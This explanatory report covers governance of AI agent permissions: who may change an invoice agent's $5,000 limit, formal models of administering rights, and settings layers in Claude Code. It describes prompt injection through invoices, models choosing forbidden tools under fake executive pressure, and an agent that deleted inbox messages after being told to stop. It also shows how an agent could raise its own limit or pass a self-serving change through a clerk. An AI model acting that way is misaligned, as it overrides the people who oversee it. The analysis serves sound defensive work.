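# Who Holds Authority to Write and Change the Permissions of AI Agents

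## Agent permissions and the power to change them

An AI agent is a computer program in which a large language model chooses actions as well as words. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, define agents as systems that join a language model to other software to call and run external tools. A tool is any operation another program offers, such as reading a database, sending an email or paying a bill. Somebody gives the agent a goal, and the model works out the steps. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), add that agents decide and act "with limited human supervision".

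A permission is a rule that lets an agent perform a specified operation on a specified resource, under any conditions the rule sets. An agent's policy is the written set of permissions and prohibitions that apply to it. Policies have to change as business needs change, so an organization that runs agents has to decide who holds administrative authority, the power to change those policies.

Suppose a distributor with 400 employees uses an agent to process invoices. The agent matches each invoice to a purchase order and pays it if the supplier is on the approved list and the amount is no more than $5,000. Larger invoices wait for a person. The accounts-payable manager, whose staff review those invoices, wants to raise the limit to $25,000. The engineer who built the agent could change the limit in a minute. The security administrator issues the agent's credentials and maintains the systems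 it connects to, while the finance director is responsible for the company's money. All four have some claim to a say in the decision, but the software doesn't determine who should make it, because anyone with the right access can change the limit.

### What the permissions consist of

The invoice agent's permissions are spread over several places. The most basic is the tool list, since an agent cannot perform an operation without a tool for it. *Zero risk isn't the job*, by the AI company Anthropic, describes an agent that helps the company's engineers with security incidents and has three tools: read-only access to production logs, access to the messaging service Slack, and the ability to draft a document.

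Credentials are the keys or tokens an agent uses to identify itself to other systems. Each credential has a scope, the range of operations and data it gives access to. The scope matters because a payment service, for example, checks only the credential and has no information about the agent's intended purpose.

Limits narrow a permission further. Examples are the $5,000 cap and a rule that the agent may read invoices but not payroll records. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (Wei and Xiong, 2026) formally defines a grant of authority to an agent, which can include a spending cap, an expiry time, a maximum number of uses, and a limit on how far the agent may pass its authority on to other agents.

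Approval rules determine which operations an agent can carry out immediately, which need a person's approval, and which are forbidden. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) describes an experiment with 113 people who had no professional software background. One group wrote "allow", "ask" or "never" rules for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions until the agent was about to act.

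Finally, there are written instructions to the model, such as "Pay only approved suppliers. Never pay more than $5,000." They look like permissions, and people often treat them that way.

### Enforced rules and instructions

An enforcement point is software that checks each of the agent's actions against the policy and blocks those the policy does not allow. For example, a payment service can reject every payment above $5,000 made with the agent's credential, regardless of the model's input or reasoning. If the limit is only in the prompt, it influences the model's output, and the model usually but not always complies. Anthropic explains in the documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, that the surrounding software enforces permission rules, while written instructions shape only what the model tries to do.

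In *Prompts Don't Protect*, Uppala (2026) tested how often instructions fail by giving three models 200 tasks designed to tempt them towards a forbidden tool. Even when the prompt listed the allowed tools and banned all others, the models picked a forbidden tool in 4%, 11.5% and 37% of tasks. When software removed the forbidden tools before the model saw the list of tools, the rate was necessarily zero. Appeals to rank, such as a message purportedly from the chief financial officer demanding an urgent $5,000 refund, worked especially well on one of the models, Claude Haiku 4.5. It picked a forbidden tool in 96% of those tasks without a list of allowed tools and in 22% with one. These rates overstate what an accounts department would see on an ordinary day, because the tasks were hostile, the test forced the model to choose some tool, and all three models are small or dated. But even a low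 failure rate matters to a firm that pays thousands of invoices.

Other experiments had similar, though uneven, results. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) found that putting an organization's rules into the prompt reduced violations in risky cases from 95.3% to 40.7%. The model lacked some of the facts it needed to apply the rules, which is a common problem. For example, an agent that cannot see whether a supplier is on the approved list cannot obey an instruction to pay only approved suppliers. *SOCpilot* (2026), which tested models that plan responses to security incidents, found that the same written policy slightly lowered violations in one model and sharply raised them in another. All the violations involved actions that needed somebody's approval. Yan describes a case outside the laboratory in which a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting,"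 but it deleted messages from her real inbox and continued after she told it to stop.

Michael and Roesner surveyed 21 proposed permission systems and found several in which a second AI model reviews the agent's actions. This reviewer is separate from the agent, but it can also misjudge those actions. Twelve of the 21 systems included a check by ordinary code or the user that does not depend on a model's judgment.

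Enforcement can also fail. *Subjects, Not Authors* (Lee and Lee, 2026) tested agents that handle confidential trade data. When the duty to protect certain fields was stated only in the prompt, those fields reached the model in all 105 cases. When software applied the duty to each tool call, they reached it in none of 105. But the software protected only the fields that the rule named, and sensitive values elsewhere got through in all seven cases tried. A restriction can also be lost between systems. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a policy that lets an agent send one summary to one person, but that somebody implements as a credential that permits sending mail. The mail service checks the credential correctly and lets through messages that the policy forbids. The distributor would have the same problem if its $5,000 limit was written in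 a policy document but the agent's credential read simply "may make payments".

Only an enforced rule has a definite set of people who can change it. If a limit is just a sentence in a prompt, anyone who can get text in front of the model has some chance of overriding it. A supplier, for example, could try by writing instructions into an invoice, which security engineers call prompt injection.

### Using a permission and changing it

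Zhou and Zhang separate decisions that settle a choice within an existing grant of authority from decisions that expand the grant. In their example, an agent is permitted to send a report to a partner's designated contact. A trusted directory identifies that contact as Alice, which settles a choice the user left open. A document the agent retrieves also contains a request to copy Bob. That request may be relevant to the task, but following it would expand the grant by adding a recipient, which the document has no authority to do.

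The invoice agent's permissions let it choose which of two approved invoices to pay first. A supplier's email asking it to push through $18,000 today is at most information, not authorization to pay.

"Approval" can mean allowing a single action or changing what an agent is permitted to do. When the accounts-payable manager approves one $12,000 invoice from the queue, the company pays that invoice and the limit stays at $5,000. If someone approves raising the limit to $25,000, the agent will pay every later invoice up to that amount without anyone reviewing it. A company can reasonably trust a person with the first kind of approval and not the second. Software can blur the two. In Claude Code, a user who approves a command can choose not to be asked again, and for some kinds of action that choice saves a standing rule. Access control theorists study the right to change rights as a separate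 subject, with its own formal models.

### The four parts of a change

A change to a policy has four parts: writing, approving, activating and enforcing. Suppose the distributor assigns each part to a different party. The engineer, as author, replaces 5,000 with 25,000 in the policy. The finance director, as approver, must consent before the change can take effect. The security administrator then activates the new policy by loading it into the payment service, and it binds the agent from that point. The payment service, as the enforcement point, compares each payment with the new number. Enforcing takes no judgment, but whoever maintains the payment service could switch the check off or exempt the agent from it.

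Lee and Lee emphasize activation, which they call publication, because a bad draft does no harm until someone makes it binding. They use "author" for the party that makes a rule binding, whoever wrote it; here, as in ordinary usage, the author is whoever wrote the text. Their emphasis on activation helps in judging whether an approval has real force. If the engineer can load a new policy without the finance director's consent, asking for that consent is optional, and the engineer will stop asking when work gets busy. Consent also means little if the version that goes live differs from the one the director approved. The director might agree to $25,000 for ten long-standing suppliers, while the live version applies that amount to all suppliers.

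The technology does not require a different person for each of the four roles. In a small team, one engineer may write a change, see no reason to consult anybody, activate it, and also run the server that checks permissions. Some products offer managed settings, which an organization's administrators fix and users cannot loosen. These take the power to activate changes away from users but may leave a single administrator with all four roles. The usual remedy is separation of duties, which divides a sensitive task so that no one person can complete it alone.

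### Widening the agent's reach without touching the limit

The accounts-payable manager could also get larger invoices paid while the policy's limit stays at $5,000. Some ways of doing this are innocent, and people may use them without noticing that they have changed a permission.

The manager could ask the engineer for another tool, such as one that makes bank transfers and has no limit check of its own. Tools often come in bundles. Under the Model Context Protocol, a common standard agents use to find and call tools, a host that admits a tool server typically admits every tool the server offers, including, as *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026) points out, any it adds later. Zhou and Zhang note that an existing tool might also start forwarding data to an outside service while keeping the same name and inputs, so that an old permission covers a new effect.

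Reclassification is a subtler way to change an agent's permissions. If the agent may pay approved suppliers, whoever edits the list of approved suppliers decides whom it may pay. The same applies to attribute-based access control in general. NIST's *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations* (2013) describes access decisions as depending on attributes of the requester, the resource and the operation. Changing an attribute can therefore change the outcome without any change to the policy text, an effect that Lee and Lee measured. A junior clerk who maintains the supplier list may thus hold administrative authority that isn't shown on any chart.

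A broader credential has the same result. If the agent's own credential causes errors and the engineer substitutes the manager's login as a quick fix, the agent can do whatever the manager can. Microsoft describes a slower version in which a team gives an agent a read-only role, later wants it to repair the faults it finds, and grants broader access than the repairs require. The company also warns that access to email, files, a ticketing system and a code repository may look harmless when each system is considered separately, but the combination allows actions that nobody authorized as a whole.

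A limit per invoice does not cap the total, so a supplier can stay under it by splitting a $20,000 bill into four invoices. Zhou and Zhang describe a related failure in which a user authorizes one purchase and the agent delegates to two others, each with permission to buy one item. The user ends up with two items, though neither agent exceeded its limit. Changes to the agent can matter too, because a new model under an old policy has the same permissions but may use them quite differently. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) lists the model, prompt, configuration, memory and any subagents among the parts that may change after an organization has decided what to allow.

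A company that guards only the number therefore leaves part of the agent's authority unguarded. A workable test is whether a change lets the agent do something it could not do before, whichever file or list the change is in.

### Why agents sharpen an old problem

Companies had to decide who could raise a clerk's payment limit long before AI agents existed. Agents make that decision more consequential, partly because they work so fast. A clerk with the wrong limit processes a few invoices before someone notices, whereas an agent may process the whole queue overnight. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, warns that agent processes can outpace human monitoring.

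Administrators also have many agents and tools to track. Some agents create sub-agents for parts of a task, and the number of tools available to them has grown quickly. Wei and Xiong cite counts of public tool servers that rise from about 50 in November 2024 to more than 10,000 in December 2025. A separate 2026 survey of 7,973 live servers found that about 41% offered tools without checking who was calling. An administrator who could review every permission change for twenty clerks may be unable to do the same for agents.

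Permissions are also likely to change more often, because nobody knows exactly what an agent will need. An ordinary program makes the requests its programmers wrote into it, but an agent, as Wei and Xiong stress, chooses its requests as it runs. Booth and colleagues leave open how to give an agent the least privilege it needs when its actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed". Organizations can start with a narrow policy and widen it repeatedly, or start with a broad one and accept the risk of granting permissions the agent doesn't need. If they start narrow, they must repeatedly decide who may widen the policy.

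Many agents work with a person's credentials. According to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview*, an agent may use the connection of the person using it, or one that belongs to the agent or that its builder set up. Microsoft reports that teams consistently cannot say clearly whether an agent acts under its own identity or a user's. After an incident, the logs may show which tool ran but not who authorized it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical case in procurement. A company gives an agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews the permissions only at the start. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's privileges, and alters contracts and approves payments without setting off an alert, because every log entry carries a trusted name. Security engineers call such an agent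 a confused deputy because it uses its authority on behalf of someone who has none.

The newest development is that an agent can write its own configuration, since many agents edit files and settings are stored in files. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organizations to prohibit agents from modifying their own privileges, and to let the people who design or operate the system decide when an action needs human approval. Lee and Lee would let an agent draft a rule but never make one binding. Anthropic's Claude Code needs approval to write to certain protected locations in most of its modes. At the distributor, a little carelessness would be enough to let the invoice agent change its own spending limit. If the file with the $5,000 limit is in a folder that the agent can write to, and the payment service reloads the file whenever it changes, the agent can write and activate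 a new limit on its own. The finance director may first learn of it from the bank statement.

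## Formal models of the right to change rights

It is easy to check whether the invoice agent can currently write to the file that holds its limit, but harder to rule out that the agent, or anyone else, could gain that access later through a series of changes that are each permitted. Computer scientists have studied this problem since the 1970s, mostly for human users and operating systems, and they know fairly precisely which versions of it a computer can solve.

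### The access matrix and the safety question

The usual starting point is the access matrix, a table with a row for each subject (a person or program that can act) and a column for each object (a file, a service or anything else a subject can act on). Each cell lists the rights that the subject has over the object. Wei and Xiong trace the idea to the computer scientists Dennis, Van Horn and Lampson. A small part of the distributor's matrix might look like this:

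| | Limit file | Supplier list | Payment service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | own, read, write | read | |
| Clerk | | read, write | |
| Invoice agent | read | read | pay |

The matrix records who has which rights at one moment. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, added commands, which are the only means of changing it. A command checks that certain rights are present in certain cells and then performs a fixed series of operations. It can enter a right into a cell or delete one, and it can create or destroy subjects and objects. In their first example, whoever creates a file receives the right "own" over it, and a further command lets an owner share the file:

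`if own is in (owner, file), then enter write into (friend, file)`

A file's owner therefore has a right to change rights. The distributor's engineer owns the limit file and could give the invoice agent write access to it with one command.

The safety question is whether any sequence of commands, starting from a given matrix, can enter a particular right into a cell that did not contain it before. If one can, Harrison and colleagues say that the right leaks and that the matrix is unsafe for it. A leak need not be bad, since any useful system lets people share things. To get an informative answer, they advise first deleting from the matrix the subjects one trusts not to pass the right on. The agent may get write access to the limit file if the engineer stays in the matrix, but no command can grant it once the engineer is deleted, because nobody then owns the file. The answer therefore depends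 on whom the company trusts, which it has to decide before any calculation starts.

Harrison and colleagues proved that the safety question is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer it correctly for every system. Their proof uses Turing machines, idealized computers that read and write symbols on an endless tape. No algorithm can determine, for every Turing machine, whether it will ever reach its final state. The proof translates any such machine into a system of access rights. Each tape cell becomes a subject that owns the subject for the next cell. The symbol in a cell becomes a right that the subject has over itself, and the machine's current state becomes a right of the subject whose cell the machine is reading. Each move of the machine becomes a command that deletes the old symbol and state and enters the new ones. If the machine moves past the last cell it has used, the command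 also creates a new subject. The right that represents the final state leaks exactly when the machine reaches that state, so an algorithm that decided safety for every system could also determine whether any Turing machine reaches its final state, which is impossible.

They also showed that there is a single fixed set of commands for which no algorithm gives the right answer for every starting matrix. It is still possible to prove that a particular system is safe, and they expected people to do so. But no algorithm can check every system, so the practical question is which restrictions make checking possible.

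One restriction is to allow only one operation per command. Commands can test for the presence of rights but never for their absence, so deleting things never helps cause a leak. A one-operation command also cannot both create a subject and give it rights, so creating more than one new subject doesn't help either. The only other commands that can help are those that enter rights, and the matrix has a limited number of cells to fill. If the system has *g* rights, and the matrix starts with *s* subjects and *o* objects, the shortest sequence that leads to a leak needs at most *g*(*s* + 1)(*o* + 1) + 1 commands before the one that leaks. For the distributor's small matrix, with four rights, three subjects and six objects (subjects count as objects too), that limit is 113. The restriction excludes most real systems, since even creating a file and recording its owner takes two operations.

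Another restriction forbids creating new subjects and objects. Safety then becomes decidable but PSPACE-complete, which means it can be decided with polynomial memory, but every known method can take exponential time in the worst case. A company with a fixed list of employees and agents falls outside this restriction if its agents can start sub-agents and pass rights to them, because each sub-agent is a new subject.

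Both restrictions apply to the whole system, but Lee and Lee's design for trade data restricts only the agents. The agents have no command for publishing a policy, and publication requires a proof of human approval that they cannot produce. Lee and Lee show that if every agreement also uses the data provider's stored policy, no sequence of agent actions can change what the agents are authorized to do, which immediately answers the safety question. They call the result "shallow by design" because they get it by removing an operation instead of analyzing what the operation could lead to. The condition about stored policies held in all 12 negotiations in which they tested it. The other conditions rest on the design of the system, and Lee and Lee ran no experiments to try to break them.

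### Roles that administer other roles

Large organizations rarely manage rights one cell at a time. Under role-based access control (RBAC), an administrator attaches permissions to roles, such as "accounts clerk", and assigns users to those roles. *The ARBAC97 Model for Role-Based Administration of Roles* (Sandhu, Bhamidipati and Munawer, 1999) describes a user as "a human being or an autonomous agent", so the model covers the invoice agent without modification. Roles can form a hierarchy in which a senior role inherits the permissions of the roles below it. Suppose the distributor has a low-limit role, which permits payments up to $5,000, and above it a high-limit role, which permits payments up to $25,000. An administrator would then raise the agent's limit by assigning it to the high-limit role.

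Somebody has to control who joins which role. A central security team can do this in a small firm, but Sandhu and colleagues had in mind enterprises with hundreds of roles and tens of thousands of users. Several systems of the time let a junior security officer take charge of a few roles, but gave that officer complete control over them, including the power to admit anybody and to change the roles' permissions. ARBAC97 divides that power into smaller pieces. It separates ordinary roles from administrative roles and states in a relation what each administrative role may do:

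`can_assign(administrative role, precondition, role range)`

A member of the administrative role may add a user to any role in the range if the user meets the precondition, which specifies roles the user must already have or lack, such as "employee and not contractor". The range is a section of the role hierarchy. In the paper's example, Alice is the security officer for an engineering project, and her range runs from the project's ordinary engineers up to, but not including, its project lead. She can make Bob a production engineer because he already belongs to the engineering department, but she cannot make him project lead or bring in Charlie, who is outside the department. If somebody later inserts a role between the two ends of the range, it automatically falls under Alice's authority. This saves work, but it also means that changing the hierarchy can widen an administrator's power without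 anyone editing the rule that grants it.

Removal has a simpler relation:

`can_revoke(administrative role, role range)`

A member of the administrative role may remove any user from any role in the range, with no precondition. Weak revocation, the basic form, removes the user only from the named role. If the invoice agent belongs to both limit roles and the security administrator removes it from the low-limit role, the agent can still pay, because the high-limit role inherits the low-limit role's permissions. Strong revocation also removes the user from all the more senior roles, but by default it has no effect if any of those roles lies outside the administrator's range.

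Role assignments also remain in force after the conditions for making them no longer hold. The system checks a precondition only when an administrator assigns a role, and the assignment stays in place if the administrator later loses the administrative role. Sandhu and colleagues defend this by arguing that administrators assign roles for the organization's reasons and not as personal favors, so Bob should keep a role that Alice assigned him even if she changes jobs.

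A parallel relation, can_assignp, covers the assignment of permissions to roles. Someone can raise the invoice agent's limit either by moving the agent to the high-limit role or by attaching the $25,000 permission to the low-limit role. Under ARBAC97, different people can hold these two powers. A third part of the model covers changes to the role hierarchy.

In ARBAC97, a chief security officer controls the administrative roles. Sandhu and colleagues considered adding a second layer of administrators to manage the first, and perhaps a third above that, but decided the extra layers were unnecessary. The chain of authority therefore ends with a person whom no rule in the model constrains.

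Later models kept the general idea but changed how an organization specifies the limits of an administrator's authority. Administrative scope derives these limits from the role hierarchy. A senior role controls a junior role if every upward path from the junior role passes through the senior one, so nobody has to maintain a separate list of ranges. Ninglekhu and Krishnan (2017), in *Attribute Based Administration of Role Based Access Control*, use attributes such as department or job title. Their rules are logical expressions about the administrator and the user, and they give a procedure for rewriting any set of ARBAC97 user-assignment rules in this form. They extended the method to role hierarchies in *ARRA* (2017), which gives an example where one administrator, Sam, has authority over every department and another, Tom, only over IT. Tom's department field then needs protection for the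 same reason as the distributor's supplier list.

### A two-step route to the higher limit

Suppose the distributor adopts these two rules:

1. `can_assign(team lead, employee, {agent editor})`
2. `can_assign(agent editor, low-limit, {high-limit})`

Both rules look sensible, since team leads know which of their staff should look after the agents, and whoever looks after an agent needs to be able to adjust it. Neither rule lets a team lead raise a limit, but the accounts-payable manager, who is a team lead, can get the invoice agent's limit raised as follows.

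| Step | Who acts | Rule | Clerk's roles afterwards | Agent's roles afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | employee | low-limit |
| 1 | Manager | 1 | employee, agent editor | low-limit |
| 2 | Clerk | 2 | employee, agent editor | low-limit, high-limit |

The manager makes a clerk an agent editor, which rule 1 allows because the clerk is an employee. The clerk then adds the agent to the high-limit role, which rule 2 allows because the agent is in the low-limit role. The finance director is not involved in either step. The clerk may be honestly doing what the manager asked.

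The manager may not need the clerk. can_assign does not require the administrator and the user to be different people, so a manager who is also an employee can use rule 1 on themselves and then apply rule 2. Changing the precondition in rule 1 to "employee and not team lead" would prevent this, but the manager could still go through the clerk. If team leads can remove agent editors as well as appoint them, the manager can take the role back from the clerk an hour later, and the agent stays in the high-limit role. Anyone who then checks the list of agent editors will find nothing unusual and would need a log of past assignments to see what happened.

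Strict ARBAC97 does not allow this chain. "Agent editor" is an administrative role, and only the chief security officer may appoint people to such roles, so rule 1 would be invalid. Researchers call this restriction separate administration. *Policy Analysis for Administrative Role Based Access Control without Separate Administration* (Yang, Gofman and colleagues) points out that real organizations often don't observe it. For example, at a university, a department chair can appoint faculty members to the admissions committee, and committee members can admit students. This ordinary arrangement has the same structure as the distributor's two rules. *Policy Analysis for Self-administrated Role-Based Access Control* (Ferrara, Madhusudan and Parlato) adds that the restriction suits organizations less as they spread administration among ordinary staff.

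The distributor could have the security administrator appoint agent editors, or reserve the move to the high-limit role for the finance director. It could also add a constraint that keeps certain roles apart. Each option slows some legitimate work, and the company can choose sensibly among them only if it knows the chain exists.

The chain gets shorter if the invoice agent runs with an agent editor's credentials. This could happen if the clerk set up the agent under their own login and later became an editor. The access system identifies the request only as coming from an agent editor, so rule 2 lets the agent add itself to the high-limit role. No team lead has to act, and no person has to decide anything. A supplier's invoice with hidden instructions might be enough to make the agent do this. Ferrara and colleagues described a general form of this problem in 2013. They wrote that a chain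 of role changes normally requires several people to collude, but if the administrators are computer programs, an attacker only has to exploit the programs. When applying Harrison and colleagues' test, a company may therefore count an editor as trustworthy only if every agent using that editor's login is trustworthy too.

Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, propose that agents should have their own identities instead of impersonating users, and that authority should narrow with each delegation. The distributor's clerk could then let the agent pay small invoices without also giving it the power to edit agents. A separate identity does not help, however, if someone makes it an agent editor. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a stricter arrangement based on capabilities, which are references that both identify an object and carry the authority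 to use it. An agent can then do only what its references allow. If it has a reference for paying invoices but none for changing roles, text in an invoice cannot lead it to use the clerk's other powers.

### Checking for chains automatically

A two-step chain is easy to spot when the company has only two rules, but people will miss some chains among hundreds of rules that different departments wrote at different times. The formal version of this problem, called role reachability, is to determine whether a particular user can ever come to hold a particular role, given the current role memberships and the administrative rules. For the distributor, the user is the invoice agent and the role is high-limit.

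If the lists of users and roles are fixed, a computer could in principle examine every possible combination of memberships, but there are far too many to check in practice. With 400 employees, one agent and the five roles in the example, there are 2^2005 combinations, a number with more than 600 digits. Jha, Li and colleagues, in *Towards Formal Verification of Role-Based Access Control Policies*, proved that this security analysis is PSPACE-complete in general, and that several restricted versions are just as hard. *Policy analysis for Administrative Role-Based Access Control* (2011) reached the same result for reachability and connected it with planning, the branch of artificial intelligence that searches for sequences of actions leading to a goal. Lee and Lee remark that planning agents are designed to break a goal into permitted steps, so an agent that meets an obstacle may look for such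 a sequence itself.

Worst-case results are a poor guide to typical policies. In *Efficient Policy Analysis for Administrative Role Based Access Control*, Stoller, Yang and colleagues later identified kinds of policy that organizations actually use and designed algorithms for them. Without separate administration, the analysis has to follow everybody, since any employee might become an administrator and then help somebody else. When Yang and colleagues ran an earlier program on a university policy with 150 users, it failed to finish within six hours on four of eight randomly chosen questions. They made the analysis practical partly by working backwards from the goal and discarding every rule that could not contribute to it. For example, the analysis would immediately discard a rule about who may join the distributor's warehouse team.

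Ferrara and colleagues found that the analysis does not need to track every user. If a policy has *k* administrative roles and a user can reach the goal, then some chain reaches it with at most *k* + 1 users changing roles. A helper is necessary only if, at some moment, they are the only holder of an administrative role that the chain needs. The chain still works without the other helpers. Each remaining helper corresponds to a different administrative role, so there are at most *k* helpers plus the user who reaches the goal. The distributor has two administrative roles, team lead and agent editor, so it needs to check only chains in which at most three users change roles, however many people it employs.

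Their tool went further by simplifying the policies before analyzing them. On test policies with thousands of users, it often had to follow only three or four users. They also tried the simplification on very large policies that did observe separate administration, with 600 to 40,000 roles and 1,000 to 200,000 rules. Most of these shrank to equivalent policies with very few roles, sometimes only one. An ordinary computer can check a policy of that size whenever somebody proposes a new rule.

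A check can go out of date when the company hires someone. *Automated Symbolic Analysis of ARBAC-Policies* (Armando and Ranise, 2010) avoids this with a symbolic method, which represents whole sets of situations as logical formulas and works for any number of users and roles. The method works backwards from a goal, which for the distributor is "the agent is in the high-limit role". Rule 2 could have produced that from any situation in which someone is an agent editor and the agent is in the low-limit role. Rule 1 could have produced that situation from any in which someone is a team lead, someone is an employee and the agent is in the low-limit role. The company's present situation fits this description, so the goal is reachable through the chain of Rule 1 followed by Rule 2. An analyst can also list users whom the method should assume will not assign roles, much as Harrison and colleagues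 delete trusted subjects. If the manager is listed and the company has no other team lead, the chain is no longer possible.

The method handled only some preconditions that require a user *not* to have a role. A careful company might write such preconditions, since they are a common way to stop a user from holding two particular roles at once. Armando and Ranise had tested only a prototype, with encouraging results.

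A more serious gap is that both Ferrara and colleagues and Armando and Ranise analyze changes in who belongs to a role but treat the role's permissions as fixed. If somebody attaches the $25,000 permission to the low-limit role, the agent gains it without changing roles, and these tools still correctly report that the agent cannot reach the high-limit role. They also miss any route outside the role system, such as a limit file that the agent can write to. A clean result is good evidence about the rules that someone entered into the tool, but it doesn't cover the rest of the company's software.

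### Influence without administrative rights

Roles also fit agents only roughly. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes a "support assistant" role whose permissions should vary with the customer, the state of the support ticket and the sensitivity of the data. An organization can create more roles to capture these differences, but then it has more rules to administer and more chains to check.

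The models also leave out how administrators reach their decisions. They cover who may make a change, but not who wrote the text that this person adopted. Suppose the invoice agent has its own credentials and no administrative role, and the distributor has closed every chain that its tools could find. The agent prepares a weekly list of suggested settings, and one week the list includes its own move to the high-limit role. The clerk, who is an agent editor, skims the list and applies it. In ARBAC97 this is an ordinary assignment by an authorized administrator. Lee and Lee observe that the model cannot represent a party that lacks administrative permissions but whose output becomes the content of an administrative decision. They accept that their own proof has the same limitation, and warn against treating it as a guarantee for the whole system, since it covers only the smaller half of the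 problem.

*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) tries to model some of this influence formally. It uses a graph that connects two agents when they share a resource or communicate and one's potential influence on the other exceeds a threshold. An analyst can then look for groups of agents that could together do what none of them is permitted to do alone. However, the organization has to choose the threshold, and it is much harder to judge how far one agent can sway another, or harder still, how far a draft sways a tired clerk, than to look up who belongs to a role.

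## Who can edit an agent's settings in current products

Commercial agent products arrange their settings in layers, and different people can edit different layers. The company that trains the model sets the top layer. Below that are the settings chosen by the customer's administrators, a project's shared files, each user's preferences, and the options someone picks for a single session. The product combines these layers into the permissions that apply when the agent acts. A person's control over those permissions depends on which layer they can edit and which other layers override it.

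The distributor's engineer maintains the payment software with a coding agent, which edits files and runs commands. That agent's settings matter to the finance director because they determine whether it may edit the file that contains the invoice agent's $5,000 limit. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are coding agents. Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is a cloud service that could hold the limit itself.

### The model developer's layer

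OpenAI and Anthropic each publish rules on whose instructions their models should follow. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks OpenAI's rules first, then the instructions of the business that builds an application on the model, then the user's. Text in a web page, a quoted document or a tool's output has no authority by default. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models generally gives the most trust to Anthropic, then to operators (businesses that build on Claude), then to users. Operators can restrict or adjust what Claude does for users, within limits that Anthropic sets. Claude should treat instructions inside an email or document as information, not commands.

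If the distributor builds its invoice agent on either company's model, the distributor's instructions rank above those of the staff who use the agent, and a supplier's hidden instructions rank below both. The distributor cannot edit this ranking. Like other written instructions, the ranking only shapes the model's behavior. So if the model treats a supplier's text as a command, it can still send a payment unless an enforcement point blocks it.

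### Layers in Claude Code

The customer's own layers come below that. Anthropic ranks five levels of settings for Claude Code, and when a setting has different values at different levels, the value at the highest level applies.

| Level, highest first | Where the settings are | Who can edit them |
|---|---|---|
| Managed | Anthropic's admin console, or a policy on each device | The organization's Owners, or whoever manages its devices |
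| Command line | Options given when Claude Code starts | The person starting the session, for that session only |
| Project local | A private file in the project folder | That user |
| Shared project | A file in the project's code repository | Anyone who can commit changes to the repository |
| User | A file in the user's home folder | That user |

For most settings, a team's shared file is closer to a recommendation, because any member can override it with a private file or a command-line option. Only settings made at the managed level apply regardless of what people prefer.

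Claude Code combines the permission rules from all levels instead of using only one level's list. According to Anthropic's *Configure permissions*, it then checks "deny" rules first, "ask" rules next and "allow" rules last, and applies the first rule that matches. A deny rule at any level therefore overrides an allow rule at any other.

Suppose the distributor's security administrator puts the first of these rules in the managed settings, and the engineer puts the second in a personal settings file:

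```
Administrator:  "deny":  ["Edit(//srv/payments/limit.json)"]
Engineer:       "allow": ["Edit(//srv/payments/limit.json)"]
```

The double slash marks a path that starts at the top of the disk. Claude Code adds both rules to the combined list, matches the deny rule first, and blocks the edit. It would still block the edit if the engineer gave the allow rule on the command line. If the administrator had allowed the edit and the engineer had denied it, Claude Code would block it in the engineer's own sessions.

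The administrator's rule only partly protects the file. Anthropic warns that the rule covers Claude Code's own editing tools and the file commands Claude Code recognizes, but not a script that opens the file directly. The agent might still replace 5,000 with 25,000 by writing and running a short Python program. To prevent that, the administrator also needs the sandbox, which uses the operating system to restrict what the agent's commands can read and write.

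Because the rules are merged, users can also add permissions the administrators never considered. If no managed rule mentions the payment test server, the engineer can allow the agent to use it without asking anyone. Administrators can prevent this with the `allowManagedPermissionRulesOnly` setting, which makes Claude Code ignore permission rules from every other level. This includes users' own restrictions, so Anthropic advises administrators to move the deny and ask rules they rely on into the managed settings first. Otherwise, an engineer who had forbidden the agent to touch the limit file would lose that protection.

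Shared project settings need more caution because anyone who opens a downloaded project also receives its settings file. Allow rules in that file have no effect until the user trusts the folder, while deny and ask rules apply immediately. Users can also change the shared file without meaning to edit a policy. When someone chooses not to be asked again, Claude Code normally saves a standing rule in that person's private file, but Anthropic notes that users of its VS Code extension can choose the shared file instead. Once someone commits that file, colleagues who trust the project get the rule too.

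### Control of the managed level

Who can edit the managed level depends on how the organization delivers it. In Anthropic's web console, only Owners and Primary Owners can view or edit the managed settings. The distributor's finance director would have to ask one of them to see the current rules. An Owner edits and saves the settings as text, and each copy of Claude Code picks up the change when it next starts or at its next hourly check. The editor warns about entries that don't fit the expected format, but the Owner can still save them with a button labeled "Update with errors".

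Alternatively, a company can place the policy on each device, either as a file in a system folder or through device management software, which configures employees' computers remotely. The IT staff who run the devices then control the policy, and they may not be Owners.

An organization can use both routes, but by default Claude Code takes its policy from the highest-ranked source that contains any policy setting and ignores most of what the others contain. The console ranks above the device. Suppose the security administrator uses device management to deploy the deny rule for the limit file, and an Owner later uses the console to set a default model for everyone and nothing else. Claude Code then takes its policy from the console, and the deny rule stops applying although nobody edited or deleted it. Anthropic says that Claude Code shows no warning about a source it skips, though a user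 who runs `/status` can see it listed.

A setting called `managedSourcesBehavior` can make Claude Code combine the sources instead. It has to be in the highest-ranked source, so at the distributor the Owners decide whether the security administrator's rules apply. The risk of combining them is that allow rules from lower-ranked sources also become part of the policy.

Several teams can each maintain a policy file in a shared system folder, and Claude Code merges the files in alphabetical order by name. It combines lists, but for a setting with a single value, it uses the value from the later file. A team that can write to `20-security.json` can therefore override a single-value setting in `10-telemetry.json`.

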